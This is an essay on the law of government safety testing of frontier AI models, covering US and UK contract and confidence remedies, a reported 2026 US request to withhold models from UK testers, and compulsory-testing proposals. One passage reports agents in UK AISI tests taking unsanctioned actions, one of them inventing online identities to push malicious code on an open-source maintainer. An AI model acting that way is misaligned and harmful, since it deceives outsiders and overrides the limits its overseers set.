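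The wording of the agreement could rule out even that. Under NIST's consortium template, neither side can claim consequential damages, and in Allegra the value of a lost asset was classed as consequential. Spectrum recovered damages even though its contract also limited them, so much depends on the exact clause. A developer could ask for a fixed sum for each breach to avoid the problem, though the government's lawyers would probably resist.

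Most developers would rather stop the misuse than be compensated years later. A private company can sometimes get an injunction against a business partner that is about to break a confidentiality agreement. Allegra noted that this is presumably impossible with a government contract, because courts don't order the United States to perform its contracts. Spectrum got its award more than eight years after the Air Force started misusing its information, and a jailbreak would have been useless for most of that time.

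Classified testing could make a lawsuit impossible. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a contract dispute over a stealth aircraft, state secrets prevented the courts from deciding one side's defense, and the Supreme Court let neither party recover from the other. A developer whose only evidence of misuse was a classified operation could also be left without a remedy. Even where a promise is binding and provable, a statute may override it, for example by requiring an agency to keep records it had agreed to delete.

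### The British position

English courts normally presume that businesses intend their agreements to be legally binding. Clear wording to the contrary overrides this presumption, and the UK's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contain such wording. The government therefore couldn't sue under the memorandum if Google DeepMind stopped giving UK AISI "priority technical access", and the company couldn't sue if officials failed to hold the technical exchanges described there.

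Parties can still make binding contracts under a non-binding framework. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), companies in the paper trade had signed a document stating that it was not a "formal or legal agreement". The House of Lords respected that statement but enforced individual orders that one company had placed and another had accepted. Similarly, a signed set of terms for testing one version of Gemini could be a contract even though the general memorandum is not. The memoranda allow for this, since the parties agreed that the memoranda would not affect any binding agreements.

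A developer without a contract could still rely on the duty of confidence, which English judges developed separately from contract law. The usual test comes from *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers)* (1969). Marco Coco had designed a moped engine and shared the details with a company that was thinking of making it. The talks broke down, and the company brought out its own moped with a similar engine. Mr Justice Megarry held that someone in Coco's position must show that:

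- the information was confidential
- he gave it to the recipient in circumstances that created a duty to keep it confidential
- the recipient used it without permission and to his detriment.

Coco's evidence was weak, and the judge refused to stop production before a full trial. The company promised to set aside a royalty on each engine in case it lost.

The duty of confidence arises if a reasonable recipient would have realized that the information was confidential. UK AISI could hardly deny that a model without safeguards meets this test, because it uses code names for companies and restricts access to named staff. The phrase "not legally binding" in a memorandum probably wouldn't remove the duty either, since it shows only that the parties didn't want a contract. A department that used Alder's description of its filters to get around them would have a weak defence.

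The jailbreak itself is a harder case, because the testers found it rather than receiving it from Alder. Alder could argue that they used confidential information to find it. English judges sometimes stop a recipient from using confidential information as a "springboard", meaning a head start over people who have only public information. That reasoning fits a team that had six weeks with an unreleased model and a description of its filters, but it fits less well if the team used only methods that a customer could try, or once the product has been on sale for a year.

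The third part of the test again raises the question of whether Alder must prove loss. Megarry wondered whether a claimant must always show detriment, and later judges haven't fully settled the point. If detriment isn't required, Alder wouldn't have to prove that it lost any customers to win a ruling that a department had acted unlawfully.

Such a ruling would probably be a declaration. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, courts can't grant an injunction against the Crown in an ordinary civil claim, but they can declare the parties' rights and award damages. British departments usually obey declarations, so one might help Alder more than a small award would. Alder could also ask for judicial review, on the ground that the department had unfairly broken a clear promise. However, judges allow departments to break promises for good enough public reasons, and are cautious about second-guessing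 them on national security.

### The power to stop giving access

No developer appears to have sued either government over a testing agreement. The arrangements have lasted mainly because the institutes want access to the next model and the developers can refuse it. Events in autumn 2026 tested this leverage, although much of the account comes from unnamed officials.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that Politico relied on two unnamed sources, one of them a senior US official. The US official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of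 OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its director, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly also helped to stop CAISI from publishing. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

It is better established that UK AISI didn't get Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September. Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to a set of American organizations. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of Politico's story, quotes Anthropic's announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as soon as possible. This fits the reported request but doesn't prove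 that the request was why UK AISI lacked access. Anthropic declined to comment.

In OpenAI's case, by contrast, De Zoete wrote that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI may have supplied the model before the White House made the request, or after the American review. None of these reports gives a date for the request.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the decision and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The president's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the reversal also lacks public confirmation. Kanishka Narayan announced that month that UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon, but this doesn't confirm the reversal because Google wasn't one of the companies named in the reported request.

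The British government's reaction suggests that it had no legal way to insist on access. According to Business Standard, officials played down the effect and stressed how closely the two countries were working together. None is reported to have accused Anthropic of breaking an agreement. An enforceable right to access would have been valuable, because access had been central to Prime Minister Andy Burnham's pitch at the United Nations that week for Britain to play a leading part in AI safety.

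The request also constrained the developers, who, according to enikos.gr, had to choose between withholding their models from one of the world's best-funded government testers and annoying the White House. They could withdraw from UK AISI with modest consequences. Withdrawing from the American institute could be far more damaging, because the same government can impose export controls or cut off federal contracts, as happened to Anthropic twice in 2026. Developers therefore have the least bargaining power with the US government, which is also the government most able to misuse their test results.

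A developer still has some leverage without threatening to leave the agreement. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI and other companies talked to administration officials in June about preserving CAISI's power. They evidently cared which part of the government tested their models.

### What leaving can protect

The threat of withdrawal works best against an institute that misuses results itself, because the institute would lose access to the next model. It works less well against another agency. If the military hacking unit exploits the flaw that Alder's model found in office software and Alder withdraws, CAISI loses its testing partner, while the unit keeps what it gained. CAISI might then be more careful about sharing, but only if it knew what the unit had done. A developer also has to learn of the misuse, or it will keep supplying models.

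Once Alder finds out, leaving the agreement stops the government from testing its next model under it. But agencies that already have the results keep them, and the people who ran the test still remember what they saw. This matters most for the weapons transcript, which doesn't go out of date.

Alder can do more about the jailbreak by repairing its safeguards than by leaving. If it knows about the software flaw, it can tell the software's maker, and once customers install a fix, the hacking unit can no longer use the flaw against them. These remedies are fast and don't need a judge. They depend on the testers telling Alder what they found, so a developer should value a right to prompt and full reports at least as highly as a right to sue. These remedies could fail if a finding is classified, because Alder might be forbidden to pass it on.

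### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Neither country had made government testing of frontier models compulsory by autumn 2026. In Britain, Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He defended the voluntary system by pointing out that UK AISI was already getting early access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Mythos 5.1 episode weakened that argument two months later.

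UK AISI's own tests have added to the case for legislation. In late July it ran 122 tests of agents, models that can use software tools, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the tests. An agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no harm from it. UK AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, so ordinary customers wouldn't have faced quite the same risk. But a government test could evidently harm outsiders, and a voluntary agreement between the institute and a developer gives them no rights.

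In her September letter to Narayan, published by the House of Commons, the committee chair Chi Onwurah also asked whether the government was considering statutory requirements and what rules existed for reporting incidents. She asked about conflicts of interest at a public research funder whose chair had taken a role at Anthropic, including how the funder protects commercially valuable information. She did not ask about limits on what the government may do with test results.

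The American position is similar. The White House framework is voluntary, although the president's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program, with heavy fines for deploying a model without doing so. The bill mostly covers what companies must hand over, and doesn't appear to restrict what agencies may do with the results.

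Leaving out enforceable limits on use would be a serious omission in a compulsory scheme, because a law that required testing would take away the developer's power to withhold its next model. The EU partly addressed this by giving its officials a duty to delete information as well as the power to demand it.

Congress has already passed a stricter law for official statistics. Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, a federal agency that collects information for statistical purposes under a promise of confidentiality can use it only for those purposes, unless the people who supplied it consent to another use. An official who willfully gives it to an agency that isn't entitled to it commits a felony. Congress could write a testing law the same way, with a longer list of permitted purposes. A prosecutor could then charge an official who gave the jailbreak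 to a hacking unit, and Alder wouldn't have to prove that it had lost any money.
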